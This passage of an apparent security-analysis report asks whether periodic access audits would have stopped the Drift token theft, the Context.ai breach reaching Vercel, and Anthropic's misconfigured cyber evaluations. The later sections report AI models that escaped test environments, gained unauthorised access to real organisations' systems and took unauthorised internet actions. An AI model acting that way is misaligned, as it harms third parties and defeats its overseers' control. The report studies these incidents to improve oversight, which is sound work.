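Narrower access might have reduced the damage considerably. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, so Google's analysts think they mainly wanted credentials. People sometimes paste credentials into support requests, although the analysts don't report which kind of record contained the most. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the data taken from that company as mostly business contacts, internal sales account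 data and basic case data. Even under the strictest limits on access, the attackers would still have obtained the sales records, because Drift had a good reason to read them.

Another part of the attack shows the benefit of narrow access. On 9 August the attackers used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers could have reached only the accounts that somebody had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same company.

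A customer's audit could not have fixed the weakness at Salesloft. CyberScoop reported that the company hadn't explained how the attackers obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, or why the tokens were there. A justification record could include where a vendor stores the tokens it receives, but the customer would have to rely on the vendor for that information.

The records would still have been useful after the theft. On 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised and to review all their Drift integrations. A company with a current list of connections could have begun revoking them that day, without first having to find out what Drift could reach. Salesforce Ben reported that Salesforce restored its links to Salesloft's other products on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. Companies therefore also needed to know which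 work depended on Drift.

### An AI office suite at Vercel

An incident at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, is a better example of access granted without a good reason. In June 2025 the start-up Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, and Vercel's Google settings appear to have let the employee grant this access to its Google Workspace.

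Attackers later broke into Context.ai's cloud environment and took some users' OAuth tokens. Trend Micro dates the use of the Vercel employee's token to March 2026. Vercel (2026) explains that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker then decrypted settings that some customers had stored with Vercel. Such settings often include passwords and API keys for other services, so the employee's experiment with an office suite exposed other companies' credentials.

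Push Security, a security vendor, infers that the employee had tried the suite, barely used it and then forgotten about it. It argues that a routine audit could have found and removed the connection. This is plausible, but neither company has confirmed that the employee had stopped using the suite. Vercel describes the suite only as a tool "used by a Vercel employee", and neither company has published the date of the grant.

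The evidence that access outlived the product is stronger. Context.ai shut down the suite in March after discovering the break-in, but on 19 April Vercel urged all Google Workspace administrators to check for the app immediately. Closing a vendor's servers doesn't delete the permission in a customer's Google account, so some organisations were probably still granting access to a product that no longer existed.

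This connection would probably have failed several tests if Vercel had audited it. The company is unlikely to have recorded a purpose for a tool that an employee signed up for alone, and "Allow All" is far too broad for writing documents. If the employee had forgotten the suite, the connection would also have failed the test for a current purpose. But an auditor would first have had to find the connection, which required a list of the apps that employees had connected to their Google accounts. An audit that started from the company's official AI projects would have missed it.

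Push Security also suggests a simpler safeguard of requiring an administrator's approval before an employee can connect a new app. That would have prompted somebody to ask about the purpose on the first day. An audit is still necessary for access already in place.

Vercel's advice to its customers also shows why removing a connection must include revoking its credential. The company warned that deleting a project or an account would not eliminate the risk because the stolen credentials might still work elsewhere, so customers had to replace the credentials before deleting either.

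### A network route that nobody intended

In the fourth case, the connection had no purpose because nobody knew it existed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into fictional targets inside a closed environment. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but it was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

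The earliest incidents date from April 2026. Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and identified all three by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the incidents.

This route fails every test because it had no purpose, no approved permissions and no owner. An audit based on documents would still have missed it, because the environment's description would have listed no internet connection to check. Somebody had to try reaching the internet from inside the environment to find the route.

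A single attempted connection from the environment would have exposed the fault, whereas reading the logs would have been a much less reliable way to find it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents involved only six of them. An auditor who read 1,000 of those logs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

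Anthropic now tells its testing partners to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the only outside connection allowed is to the model itself. Software also watches the runs and stops a model that unexpectedly gets online. These checks suit the fault better than a quarterly audit because people often set up new test environments, and any of them could have the same mistake.

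Since early April, before it discovered the incidents, the company had cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. An audit that covers only the systems an organisation runs itself can have the same gap, because the organisation's agents may also operate in a supplier's systems.

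Anthropic's post also describes a review, though of training environments rather than access. In April the company froze changes to these environments and reviewed them all again. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks and wrong settings, and restored those only after someone had fixed them. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring software as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. An owner who is sure that a connection is needed could also dismiss a correct warning from an auditor's software.

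Access granted on purpose can lead to similar harm. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's security tests. The testers had given the model internet access, so an audit would probably have found a purpose, an approval and an owner for the connection. Preventing the unauthorised actions would have required a check on each action the model took.

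### Whether a quarterly audit would have come in time

The table shows which audits would have come before the harm. It leaves out the consumer lender, which published no dates and reported no attack.

| Case | When the connection was open | When the harm occurred | Quarterly audits before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | From the day each customer connected it | 8–18 August 2025 | All since that day, the last in early July |
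| Context.ai's suite at Vercel | From June 2025 at the earliest | March 2026 | Up to three, in July, October and January |
| Misconfigured evaluations | From April 2026 at the latest | From April 2026 | Possibly none |

Quarterly audits would have had their best chance of catching a connection in the Vercel case. If the employee connected the suite soon after its release, there would have been time for three audits. If each audit had an independent 50% chance of catching the connection, the chance of all three missing it would have been one in eight. But all three would have missed it if the auditor's list left out apps that employees had connected themselves.

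Auditing more often would have helped very little in the Drift case. The theft lasted 11 days, so a quarterly audit had about a 12% chance of falling within it, and the auditor would still have had to notice the unusual exports. The outcome depended on how strictly the earlier audits had limited the connection. The evaluations needed a check before the first run. An audit in early July would have come after the earliest incidents, though it might have revealed them a few weeks sooner.

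### What selected cases cannot show

These cases became public because something went wrong or, in the lender's case, because the builders chose to write about it. A company that removed Context.ai's suite in January 2026 had no incident to report in April. Vercel believes the token theft potentially affected hundreds of the suite's users across many organisations, but nobody has published how many others had already disconnected it. The figure of 700 organisations for Drift likewise excludes any that had stopped using the agent and revoked its access by July.

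The value of audits can't be judged from the victims alone, because companies that escaped by removing a connection aren't among them. Suppose 1,000 companies had connected a chat agent and half of them ran audits, which led 200 to remove the connection. If attackers then robbed the remaining 800, 300 of the victims would have run audits. That could make audits look useless, even though they had reduced the risk for audited companies by 40%. These numbers are invented, and the accounts of the Drift theft don't include the real ones, such as how many victims had audited their connections or how many companies escaped.

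Hindsight also makes the tests look better than they are. The "Allow All" grant at Vercel is easy to pick out now that everybody knows what it led to, but in January 2026 an auditor might have had only a few seconds to judge it among hundreds of mostly harmless lines. Likewise, many sensible owners would have approved Drift's access to support cases.

Anthropic's August post includes a few of the less dramatic failures that usually go unreported. When the company reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising any outside system. The company began this review only after the serious incidents, so the findings are a poor guide to how often such faults occur or how often routine checks catch them.

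Companies could collect some of the missing evidence with little effort. When Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app, any organisation could have searched for it in both its current connections and its old audit records. A match only in the old records would mean that the organisation had granted the access and removed it before the theft became public. If many organisations counted such matches after each vendor breach, and also reported the connections that their audits had approved and attackers later used, they would begin to build a fair record of what audits prevent.
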